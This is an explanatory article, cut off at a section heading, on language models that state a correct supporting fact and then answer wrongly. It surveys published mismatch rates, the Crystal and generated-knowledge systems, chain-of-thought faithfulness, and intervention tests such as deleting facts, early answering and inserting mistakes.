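# When a language model states a correct fact and still answers wrongly

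## What does it mean to state a correct fact and not use it?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict text one short piece (a *token*) at a time. It can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out some facts or reasoning. Writing first often improves the answers, and it gives people something to read when they want to know where an answer came from. Sometimes, though, the model writes something true that points towards the right answer and then gives a wrong one (a *fact-answer mismatch*).

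*CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the same name that writes a statement about a question and then answers the question with that statement in its input. One school science question asked whether an anemometer measures (A) wind direction, (B) wind speed, (C) air pressure or (D) air temperature. Crystal wrote "An anemometer measures wind speed and direction", which is true, but picked C instead of the correct answer, B.

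The statement counts against C, but it lists both wind speed and wind direction, so a reader who knew nothing else about anemometers would still have to choose between A and B. An instrument could measure air pressure as well as wind speed and direction, so the statement doesn't rule out C by itself. C is ruled out because the question has only one right answer, the statement lists the other two options, and it is common knowledge that barometers measure pressure. If Crystal had picked "wind direction", the answer would have been just as wrong, but it would not have gone against the statement. A *supporting fact* is a true statement that, together with the question and ordinary knowledge, favours the correct answer or rules out a wrong one. The anemometer statement is a supporting fact because it helps rule out "air pressure".

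Alongside Crystal's answer, Liu and colleagues printed the answer of a second model, which they had trained on the same datasets to go directly from question to answer. It chose wind speed. This does not show that Crystal would also have answered correctly without its statement, because the two models have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights hold a model's *learned knowledge*, as opposed to what is written in its current input. Crystal's weights came from a different training process, which rewarded it for writing statements that improved its own answers. Testing whether the statement did any harm would require giving Crystal the same question without it, and the published example does not include that run.

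The example is also narrower than it looks. Crystal outputs the letter of an option, not its words, so its actual answer was "C". The published answer is also based on this single statement. Crystal normally samples ten statements per question and combines the predictions it makes from them, so the full system may well have answered the anemometer question correctly.

### Facts in one step, the answer in the next

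Systems like Crystal have a *knowledge generation step*, which writes facts about the question, and an *answering step*, which answers with those facts in its input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, set out a plain version of this arrangement that needs no extra training. (Jiacheng Liu is the first author of both papers.)

For a question $q$, the generating model, GPT-3 in the paper, receives an instruction, five worked examples and the question. It then samples $M$ statements $k_1, \dots, k_M$, usually 20, from $p(k \mid q)$, the probability it gives to each possible statement given the question. The worked examples deliberately stop short of stating the answer. For the question of how many wings penguins have, the example statement is that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird. The paper considers "Penguins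 have two wings" a poor example. The answering step must therefore combine the fact with the question.

The system then puts each statement in front of the question, which gives $M$ new inputs $q_1, \dots, q_M$, and keeps the bare question as $q_0$. An answering model, which may be a different model from the one that wrote the statements, computes a probability for every option under every input. The system returns

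$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{0 \le m \le M}\ p(a \mid q_m).$$

It compares the probabilities of every option under every input and returns the option with the highest one. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) had already used much the same rule. Its system generated clarifying questions, answered them, and gave each option the best score it received with any clarification.

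Under this rule the statements compete, and a true one can lose. Suppose such a system got the anemometer question and produced these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Input to the answering step | Wind speed | Air pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| With "An anemometer measures wind speed and direction" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| With "Weather stations use anemometers" | 0.15 | 0.80 |

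The system answers "air pressure" because 0.80 is the largest number in the table. It has written a supporting fact, and that fact led the answering model to the right option in the run that used it. The second statement is also true but doesn't describe what the instrument measures, and the answering model happened to be more confident when given that statement.

Adding or multiplying the numbers in each column would have given "wind speed". In their 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues tested both alternatives on QASC, a set of school science questions. The highest-probability rule did best on average, scoring 58.3% against 56.3% for adding and 55.9% for multiplying, even though it can discard a good fact.

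The system also considers the model's answer to the question alone, and uses whichever answer has the highest confidence. One test item was the claim that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Given only the question, the model assigned the wrong answer, "yes", a probability of 1.00 to two decimal places. When it was also given the statement that the player with the lowest score wins, it assigned "no" a probability of 1.00. The system correctly answered "no", but since both probabilities round to 1.00, they differed by at most half a percentage point. With slightly less confidence in "no", the system would have answered wrongly even though it had the right fact and the model answered correctly when given it. So before treating an error in such a system as a failure to use a fact, one has to check which input the answer came from.

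### Facts and answer in one text

Most current models instead write a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before the final answer, and then give the answer in the same text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the input. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The worked reasoning is that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water's, so the pear would float and the answer is no.

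The model computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far, so the density of the pear is part of its input by the time it reaches the answer. The fact is therefore available, but it may not affect the answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully characterising the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

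Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and on factual questions much of that reasoning consists of recalled facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) extracted the facts from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, switched the reasoning off, and gave the model the question again with only the list of facts. This was in effect the two-step arrangement, with the facts taken from a chain of thought. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by the chance that at least one of several sampled answers was right.

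A mismatch between stated facts and the answer can be obvious within a single text. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model wrote that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808, then answered Atzerodt. Both dates are correct, and together they settle the question, unlike the anemometer statement. The model copied the dates from passages supplied with the question, so the example shows a failure to use facts in the input rather than facts learned in training. The problem still occurs in newer models. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 worked through logic problems correctly and then stated the wrong result.

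### When is a mismatch clear?

A case counts only if the stated fact is true, the fact bears on the choice between the answers, the model wrote it before the answer, and the answer is wrong. The anemometer and Atzerodt cases meet all four conditions. Many cases that look similar do not, usually because the fact is true and on topic but has no bearing on the choice.

In their 2021 guidelines for human raters, Liu and colleagues treat truth and helpfulness as separate matters, and they count indirect help. "Arachnids have eight legs" is helpful for a question about spiders, because anyone who knows that spiders are arachnids can complete the reasoning. But a statement that a certain sloth is a mammal, and that mammals have four limbs, does not help answer how many toes the sloth has on each limb. In an example from Shwartz and colleagues, a model answered wrongly after a statement of this kind.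 The question was which of two women believed that vaccines cause autism, and the generated statement described what autism is, which does not help distinguish the two women.

This affects how mismatches are counted. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. When all the checked facts were correct, the final answer was right only 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. The other 58.6% can't simply be counted as mismatches, because the researchers had removed statements that gave away the answer before checking, and many of the remaining facts were only related to the question. In one example, listing the first nine kings of Nepal helped the model name the tenth. The tenth king's name can't be worked out from the other nine, so a wrong answer would not have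 contradicted the list.

To influence the answer, the fact must come before it. Ye and Durrett also tested a format in which the model answers first and explains afterwards, and an explanation in that position cannot have influenced the answer. Stating the fact first makes influence possible but does not prove it, because the model may already have been on course for a particular answer and written a text to fit. This is *after-the-fact reasoning*, and in the text it can look exactly like reasoning that did influence the answer.

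A clash between a stated fact and the answer does not show that the answer is wrong. The annotators of Crystal's output labelled a statement "Contradict" if it refuted the model's answer or supported a different one. Their instructions give the example of a question about what one needs to find the length from one's big toe to one's little toe. The model's statement is "A calculator is used to calculate lengths", but its answer is "tape measure", which is right, so it would have been a mistake to follow the statement.

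### Ignored facts and outweighed facts

All four conditions concern the written text, so they don't specify how the fact affected the model internally. An *ignored fact* does not change the model's preference among the answers. An *outweighed fact* shifts that preference towards the correct answer, but not enough to change the model's choice.

The *answer margin* makes the distinction measurable. It is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer:

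$$m(k) = s(a^{*} \mid q, k) - \max_{a' \neq a^{*}} s(a' \mid q, k).$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the correct answer, $k$ is the stated fact, and $s$ is the raw score the model computes for an option before converting scores into probabilities. A positive margin means the correct answer gets the highest score. Liu and colleagues used this margin in Crystal's reward, which compares its value with and without a statement.

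$m(\varnothing)$ is the margin without the fact. If the model ignores the fact, $m(k) = m(\varnothing)$, apart from noise. If the fact is outweighed, $m(\varnothing) < m(k) < 0$. The margin might rise from −3 to −1, for example, and the answer would still be wrong. A third possibility is that $m(k) < m(\varnothing)$. In that case, a true and relevant statement pushes the model away from the right answer, perhaps because a word in it is strongly associated with a wrong option.

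Whether a fact's effect is large enough to correct an answer depends on how far ahead the wrong answer was to begin with. In the 2021 paper, one item asked for the missing number in a sentence saying that an easel can have some number "or four legs". Without help, the model gave "two" and "three" a probability of 0.45 each after rounding, with "two" very slightly ahead. Adding the statement that a tripod is a kind of easel raised "three" to 0.46, which changed the answer to the correct one. If "two" had started far ahead, the same small increase would have left the answer wrong. A fact that fails to correct an answer may therefore have had more effect on the probabilities than one that succeeds.

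The anemometer and Atzerodt cases don't include the scores that would show which kind of failure each was. Finding out takes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the stated facts or the model's internal state to see whether the answer changes. The simplest intervention is to delete the fact. If the fact was outweighed, deleting it makes the model more confident in the same wrong answer. The answer also stays the same if the fact was ignored, so distinguishing the two requires measuring the change in the margin.

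This connects mismatches to a wider debate about *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. More recent definitions are causal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the reasoning steps be causally relevant and that the conclusion depend on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that information travel from the question through the written reasoning to the answer, and calls reasoning unfaithful when information bypasses the text. A chain of thought that includes an ignored fact presents that fact as a reason for the answer, although it had no effect. A chain of thought that includes an outweighed fact is more accurate, but it omits whatever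 outweighed the fact.

### Errors of other kinds

A model can also answer wrongly by stating a false fact and using it. In another of Ye and Durrett's examples, the question was how many chapters a manga artist's best-known series has. The supplied text gave 24 for that series and 64 for a different one. InstructGPT wrote that the best-known series had 64 chapters and answered 64.

A model can also give a right answer for bad reasons. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on school mathematics problems and found two in which the model had reached the answer by coincidence. This was much more common in the self-talk experiments, where many of the clarifications that turned a wrong answer into a right one seemed unhelpful or even false to human judges.

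Finally, a model may hold a fact and never state it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and being able to recall it. A model encodes a fact if it can supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. It knows the fact only if it can also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may say correctly where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33%. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures knowledge from a model's internal computations. By that measure, models held on average 40% more knowledge than their outputs showed. In some cases a model ranked the right answer first internally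 but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A model can fail to use one fact and fail to recall another in the same answer. Crystal picked air pressure even though it had produced a statement that ruled it out. It also did not produce the fact it needed to choose between A and B, that an anemometer mainly measures wind speed. The example does not show whether Crystal's weights held that fact.

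## How often do models state the right fact and answer wrongly?

Researchers' estimates range from about 3% to more than 70%. They come from different tasks and models, and they count several things that are close to, but not exactly, stating the right fact and answering wrongly. Much of the spread comes from whether the percentage is of all questions, of wrong answers only, or only of cases in which the model reasoned correctly.

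### Early counts by human raters

The oldest counts come from people who judged generated facts. In 2021, Liu and colleagues studied generated knowledge prompting on two datasets, QASC and NumerSense (whose sentences each lack a number word). From each, they took up to 50 statements that had changed whether the answering model, T5-11b, was right or wrong. Two experts in language processing labelled each statement without knowing whether it had corrected the model's answer or made it wrong. They labelled a statement "helpful" if it supported the correct answer, "harmful" if it negated that answer or supported a wrong one, and "neutral" otherwise. The experts agreed moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

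The experts judged 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer to be helpful. Of the statements that had turned a right answer wrong, they judged 39% harmful, 21% helpful and the remaining 40% neutral. The 21% looks like a rate of mismatches, since in those cases the model received a statement favouring the right answer and switched to a wrong one. But it rests on only about six cases. The experts found 72% of the whole sample helpful, which is consistent with the other percentages only if about 29% of the statements had misled the model. The sample had at most 100 statements, so at most about 29 had misled the model, and the experts judged about six of those helpful.

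The sampling also excluded all ignored and outweighed facts, since neither kind changes whether the answer is right. In the roughly six cases it did include, the supporting fact pushed the model away from the right answer. On QASC, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.3% with the generated statements. If the sample's proportions hold for that dataset, about 7% of the questions went from right to wrong, while about 35% were wrong both with and without the statements. Any ignored or outweighed facts would be among the statements for that 35%, which nobody rated.

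Human ratings of helpfulness are also a weak guide to what a model uses. Shwartz and colleagues collected statements that had corrected a wrong answer, some from self-talk and some from versions of the system that drew on outside knowledge sources. Three crowd workers judged each statement. They rated most of the statements relevant and true, but on average rated only 40% of them helpful (kappa 0.43), compared with 93% for the same kind of statement in the 2021 study. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that a statement that looks unhelpful may still raise the right option's score by adding related words. If so, a count based on human judgement can miss facts the model used and include facts it didn't. Experiments that supply facts known to be sufficient avoid this problem, but they can't show how often a model states such facts by itself.

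Shwartz and colleagues also read up to 25 statements per task that had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 12.4% of these cases, the statement led to another correct answer that the answer key did not accept. One question asked what people usually feel when falling in love, and the statement was "Suffering from unrequited love". Errors like these in the key affect any count of wrong answers.

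For Crystal, Liu and colleagues had three experts compare the stated fact with the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. All three read the same 100 examples, four from each of 25 datasets, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. In 34% of cases the fact supported the model's answer in a non-trivial way, and in 19% it only paraphrased the question and answer together. Another 31% of the facts were on topic but could not support or refute any option, and 5% repeated the question. The remaining 11% were unrelated to the question or contradicted the model's answer.

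Cases like the anemometer, where the fact goes against the answer, could only fall within that 11%. They probably make up less of the sample than that, because the 11% also includes irrelevant statements and right answers that went against a bad statement, such as "tape measure". The largest Crystal model averaged 85% accuracy on the ten datasets it had trained on and 80% on the other fifteen, so if the examples came from that model, only about 18 of the 100 answers would have been wrong for any reason.

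Sometimes a minimum rate of wrong answers despite useful statements can be calculated from two separate figures. In *TSGP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rated 100 generated statements for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and found 64% of them useful for answering. Their best system answered 49.1% of the questions correctly. Even if every right answer came with a useful statement, about 15% of the questions would have a useful statement and a wrong answer, assuming the 100 statements were typical of those the best system used. That system ran on GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, and Sun and colleagues note that the five options did not always include a reasonable answer.

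### Nine models on cancer treatment

The broadest recent count comes from medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 2,005 decisions about cancer patients. Of these, 1,586 came from US treatment guidelines and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. In 3.1% to 9.1% of all items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it.

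A program that uses no language model did the scoring. Each model had to return a structured record, with separate fields for its decision, the next step, any information it still needed, and its reasoning. The program first repairs formatting slips. It then checks whether the decision goes in the right direction, for example whether the model stopped to ask for information when it should have. Finally it compares the content with the answer key:

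- If the right response is a treatment step, the program measures how many words the model's step shares with the guideline's, and requires an overlap of at least 0.35.
- If the right response is a request for information, it matches the requested items against a list, with the help of a synonym dictionary.
- For the colorectal cases it compares lists of drugs.

The verdict on each decision is "correct", "partial" or "incorrect". An item counts if the program finds the correct next step in the reasoning text but the verdict is "partial" or "incorrect".

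Two oncologists checked a sample of verdicts and agreed with 228 of 245. They did not check the program's finding that the reasoning mentioned the correct step, and Zhang and colleagues report no other check of it. All 17 disagreements were about whether the verdict should be "partial" or "correct", which determines whether an item can enter the count. They make up 6.9% of the judgements, about the same as the rate the program was measuring.

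A model can also mention the right step without endorsing it. Zhang and colleagues describe two situations that commonly produced these cases. In one, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one among them but then asked for more information. In the other, the model identified the test result that should decide the treatment, then presented several treatments without choosing one. In both, the model mentioned the right step but never concluded that it was right. Zhang and colleagues call these cases failures of decision rather than gaps in knowledge, but searching the text for a mention of the right step can't establish that.

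A text search can badly misread a model's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and compared the decision in their reasoning with the action they took. A simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" found a contradiction in 26.4% of the decisions it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang read the decision from a labelled line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The models had mentioned several possible actions in their reasoning, and the program often picked one that they later rejected. Zhang and colleagues read the final decisions from labelled fields, so their figure doesn't have this exact fault, but they still searched for the correct step in unlabelled reasoning text, where a model may mention a step only to rule it out.

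It is also somewhat unclear which of the decisions were wrong. The largest group, 920 items, covers points where the guideline permits several treatments. Zhang and colleagues first say the model should choose the treatment that suits the patient, but later count the same items among those where it should ask for more information before acting. By the later description, a model that listed the treatments and asked for more information was at least partly right. For the colorectal cases, the answer key is the treatment the patient's doctors gave, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. A model that mentioned that treatment but chose a more standard one may have given sound advice.

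A low rate doesn't show that a model makes better use of what it knows. The rates were highest for three models that tended to be cautious: 8.3% for Minimax M2.7, 8.4% for GLM-5 and 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate (3.1%) but also the lowest accuracy on the guideline items (15.8%). It committed to an action more readily, and the action was often wrong.

The oncology figure is best read as a rough count of a related problem, because the program looks for the correct decision itself rather than a fact that favours it. Some of the cases may therefore be closer to those of Rao and colleagues, whose models worked through logic problems correctly and then gave the wrong result.

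### Agents and reasoning models

Wang also ran a version of the poker test that makes these errors easier to count. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write four labelled lines before acting: its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule for choosing an action, and its decision. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the price by more than 0.05. It then called, matching the bet without raising it, and cited the hand's "marginal strength".

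In 218 (33.4%) of the 653 errors that Wang could analyse, the model gave reasonable estimates and the correct rule, but its decision contradicted them. The labels make it clear whether the model endorsed what it had written. Almost all of the 218 decisions erred towards caution, as did the oncology models with the highest rates. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason at length, made the same kind of error in only 8% of the cases Wang could analyse. The rule is a simplification of good poker, so some of these decisions may have been sensible play, even though they contradicted what the model had just written.

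*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) also compared models' reasoning with their actions, using bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Playing well means sometimes trying options the player knows little about. Google's Gemma 2 models wrote correct reasoning 87% of the time, but when their reasoning was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they took the option with the best results so far.

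*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) checks whether a model correctly judges that a task needs an external tool and whether it then acts correctly. The paper takes the share of cases where the judgement is right but the action is wrong, and subtracts the share where the judgement is wrong but the action is right. On tasks that all required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. This suggests a large improvement, but mismatches could still be common, because a difference of about 2 points could come from 30% minus 28% as well as from 2% minus 0%.

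Models that reason at length have more chances to write something correct and then abandon it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that over 70% of the wrong answers from models similar to OpenAI's o1 contained at least one correct line of reasoning. Other language models, which were given the correct answer, judged each line of reasoning and counted it as correct if at least one of them was confident that it led to that answer. This standard is lenient, and a promising approach to a problem is weaker than a fact that supports the answer. The more advanced models had fewer correct lines of reasoning in their wrong answers.

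Some apparent mismatches occur because the model never finished its answer. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with text and images, examined 25 questions that Qwen3-VL-32B got right in its ordinary version and wrong in its reasoning version. In 18 of them (72%), the reasoning version stopped before settling on a final answer, often after developing a plausible or partly correct solution. The sample included only questions on which reasoning had made the result worse, so the 72% is weak evidence about errors in general.

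### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Let $F$ stand for the model stating a supporting fact and $W$ for its answer being wrong. A study can report mismatches as a share of all questions, $P(F \cap W)$, as a share of wrong answers, $P(F \mid W)$, or as a share of the cases with a supporting fact, $P(W \mid F)$. The three are related by

$$P(F \cap W) = P(F \mid W)\,P(W) = P(W \mid F)\,P(F).$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It states a fact that supports the right answer for 600 questions, including 40 that it gets wrong. These 40 mismatches make up 4% of all questions, 40% of wrong answers and 6.7% of the cases with a supporting fact. If a better model gets only 50 of the same questions wrong, 30 of them after stating a supporting fact, mismatches fall to 3% of all questions but rise to 60% of wrong answers. A more accurate model can therefore look worse if a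 study examines only its errors.

The published figures also depend on the denominator. Wang's 218 cases are 33.4% of the errors that could be analysed but about 11% of all decisions with complete labels. Qwen 3.6-Plus's cases are 9.1% of oncology items but about 13% of the items it failed to get fully right. The two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that 6% to 9% "of failures" were of this kind, although their results give 3.1% to 9.1% of items.

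Whether a model has improved can depend on the denominator. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a small model trained to read research papers and tests it on a bandit problem modelled on that of Schmied and colleagues. The comparison model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and both reasoned and acted correctly in 5.7%. For PaperGuide-7B the figures were 16.5% and 8.3%. After correct reasoning, the comparison model chose wrongly 58% of the time and PaperGuide-7B 50% of the time, which the paper presents as a narrower gap between knowing and doing. As a share of all steps, however, the gap did not shrink. It was 8.0% for the comparison model and 8.2% for PaperGuide-7B, which reasoned correctly more often and so had more opportunities to act against correct reasoning.

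Some of the studies measure outcomes that the model only partly controls, so their figures would not be comparable even if they all used the same denominator. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), language models manage stock and have to work out when a hidden problem is disrupting it. Four recent models detected 84–88% of these episodes. For every model, stock ran out more often in weeks when the model had diagnosed the problem correctly than in weeks when it had missed the problem. Correct diagnosis is unlikely to have caused the shortages, since severe problems are probably both easier to notice and harder to fix. The researchers declined to rank the models by how often stock ran out in correctly diagnosed weeks.

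The table gives the main counts. The self-talk and Crystal figures describe how stated facts relate to answers in general, not how often the two mismatch.

| Study | System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and colleagues | Self-talk and related systems | Statements rated helpful, among those that corrected an answer | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | GPT-3 writing facts, T5-11b answering | Statements rated helpful, among those that turned a right answer wrong | 21% |
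| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Crystal | Facts unrelated to the question or contradicting the model's answer, among 100 examples | 11% |
| *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* | Models similar to o1 | Wrong answers with at least one correct line of reasoning | Over 70% |
| *PaperGuide* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wrong choices, among steps with correct reasoning | 58% |
| Wang | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decisions against the model's own sound estimates and rule, among 653 errors | 33.4% |
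| Zhang and colleagues | Nine models | Correct step mentioned but decision not scored correct, among 2,005 items | 3.1–9.1% |

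## How can one test whether a stated fact influenced the answer?

These counts don't measure whether the stated fact affected the model, so researchers test this by changing the fact or the reasoning around it, running the model again and comparing the results.

### Deleting the fact

In a mismatch, deleting the fact often leaves the same wrong answer, so the test has to use the *margin shift*, which is the answer margin with the fact minus the answer margin without it:

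$$\Delta(k) = m(k) - m(\varnothing).$$

A positive shift means the fact moved the model towards the correct answer, and a negative shift means it moved the model away. The table uses invented scores for the anemometer question from Liu and colleagues. The top row shows a run without the statement that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, and each row below shows a possible result of adding that statement.

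| Run (invented scores) | Wind direction | Wind speed (correct) | Air pressure | Air temperature | Margin | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fact | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 | |
| Fact ignored | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Fact outweighed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Fact pushes the wrong way | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Fact replaces one error with another | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

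In the first four rows the model answers "air pressure", and only the scores show that the fact had different effects. When the fact is outweighed, it raises the scores of both wind options, as it should, but air pressure started too far ahead. When the fact pushes the wrong way, it raises the score for air pressure.

The last row shows a weakness of the margin. The shift is zero even though the fact had a large effect. The fact ruled out air pressure, and the model then chose the other quantity in the statement, wind direction. An ignored fact always gives a shift of zero, but a fact that the model used can give one too, so one also has to check the score of every option.

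Raw scores work better here than probabilities. If there are only two options and the margin rises from −8 to −4, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.03% to 1.8%. That is a large change in the model's preference, but someone who can only sample answers might easily miss it in 100 tries. Many companies don't release their models' scores, so outsiders often have to work with sampled answers.

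If deleting the stated fact doesn't shift the answer at all, the model may not have used the information, or it may already have had the same information in its weights, so that stating it added nothing. Deleting the sentence doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

In a system with a separate knowledge generation step, deleting a fact is easy because the answering step can run without it. In a chain of thought, other sentences follow the fact, and keeping them may preserve it in another form. Suppose the model wrote "An anemometer measures wind speed and direction" and then "So it is an instrument for measuring wind". If the margin is −1 with one or both sentences and −3 with neither, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so each seems to have had no influence, but deleting both lowers the margin by 2. Having the model regenerate the later sentences avoids leftover copies,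 but it may then state the deleted fact again.

### Replacing or rewording the fact

A tester can also replace the fact with a false one and see whether the answer changes to match. The false statement has to support a different answer from the one the model already gave. Crystal had already chosen air pressure, so telling it that an anemometer measures air pressure would reveal little. If it were told "An anemometer measures air temperature" and switched to "air temperature", that would show that the model can use such a statement when answering. It wouldn't show that the original statement had any effect, because a model may respond more strongly to one sentence than to another.

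If the model keeps its answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the replacement fact, or it may have recognised it as false and relied on its stored knowledge. The second response is sensible, and a more knowledgeable model will produce it more often.

Rewording the fact without changing its meaning separates the effect of the meaning from that of the words. "Wind speed" appears both in Crystal's statement and in the correct option, so the statement could raise that option's score through word overlap alone. A tester could substitute "An anemometer shows how fast the air is moving and where it is coming from". If the margin shift stays about the same, the meaning probably caused it, but if the shift disappears, the model was probably responding to the matching words.

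In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this test to whole stretches of reasoning. They had a language model reword the opening sentences of a chain of thought without seeing the question, so that the rewording could not add anything that helped answer it. The original model then continued the reasoning and answered. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks, which suggests that the benefit of the reasoning did not depend on its exact wording. Some answers could still have changed from right to wrong while a similar number changed from wrong to right, leaving accuracy about the same.

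An edit can also change the answer because the new text is in an unfamiliar style or clashes with the sentences around it, regardless of what it means. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It found that models trained to reason at length are mostly robust to edits to their reasoning, but that changes of style do affect them.

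*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make more natural edits to a chain of thought. A language model keeps the opening and writes a new continuation with a deliberate error. In one geometry problem, the original reasoning correctly divides by the hypotenuse to compute a sine, and the faulty version divides by another side in the same fluent style. FACT-E then has the model choose between the two continuations. This measures whether the model can recognise the sound reasoning, which it could do without using that reasoning to answer. The same editing method would also suit tests that measure the answer.

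### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also ran two tests that many later studies have copied. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each.

In the *early answering* test, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They also made it answer with no reasoning. If a shortened chain gives the same answer as the full one, the missing sentences were not needed to reach it. For each task, they plotted how often the answers matched against how much of the reasoning they had kept, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the model would have given the same answer however much of the reasoning was kept.

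In the *adding mistakes* test, a version of the model without chat training rewrote one sentence to include an error. The chat model then continued from the faulty sentence and answered. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. The researchers scored this test in the same way, and judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible.

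| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering score | Adding mistakes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
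| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, which are the closest to the anemometer question. The model answered 84–96% of these science questions correctly, so their scores mostly describe questions on which it was right with or without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did not report separate scores for wrong answers, so the results don't establish that models ignore the facts in most mismatches about science.

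Reasoning can also influence answers without improving them. On LogiQA, reasoning barely changed accuracy, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score on both tests. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed some answers and accuracy fell by almost five points.

Early answering can be adapted to a single fact by cutting the text just before the fact and again just after it, then comparing the two answer margins. This measures the fact's effect given the earlier text, but it misses effects that depend on later sentences. For example, when InstructGPT compared the ages of George Atzerodt and Andrew Johnson, neither birth date settled the question alone. A cut after the first date might have shown no shift even if the model was going to use both.

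In the mistake test, the model samples the rest of its reasoning again after the edited sentence, and some answers would change on a second sampling even without a mistake. A fair comparison therefore needs runs that resample from the same point with the original sentence in place.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths. The dots gave the model more tokens to process before it answered, but accuracy did not rise. Extra text alone does not explain why reasoning helped, at least for this model.

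#### What later studies made of these tests

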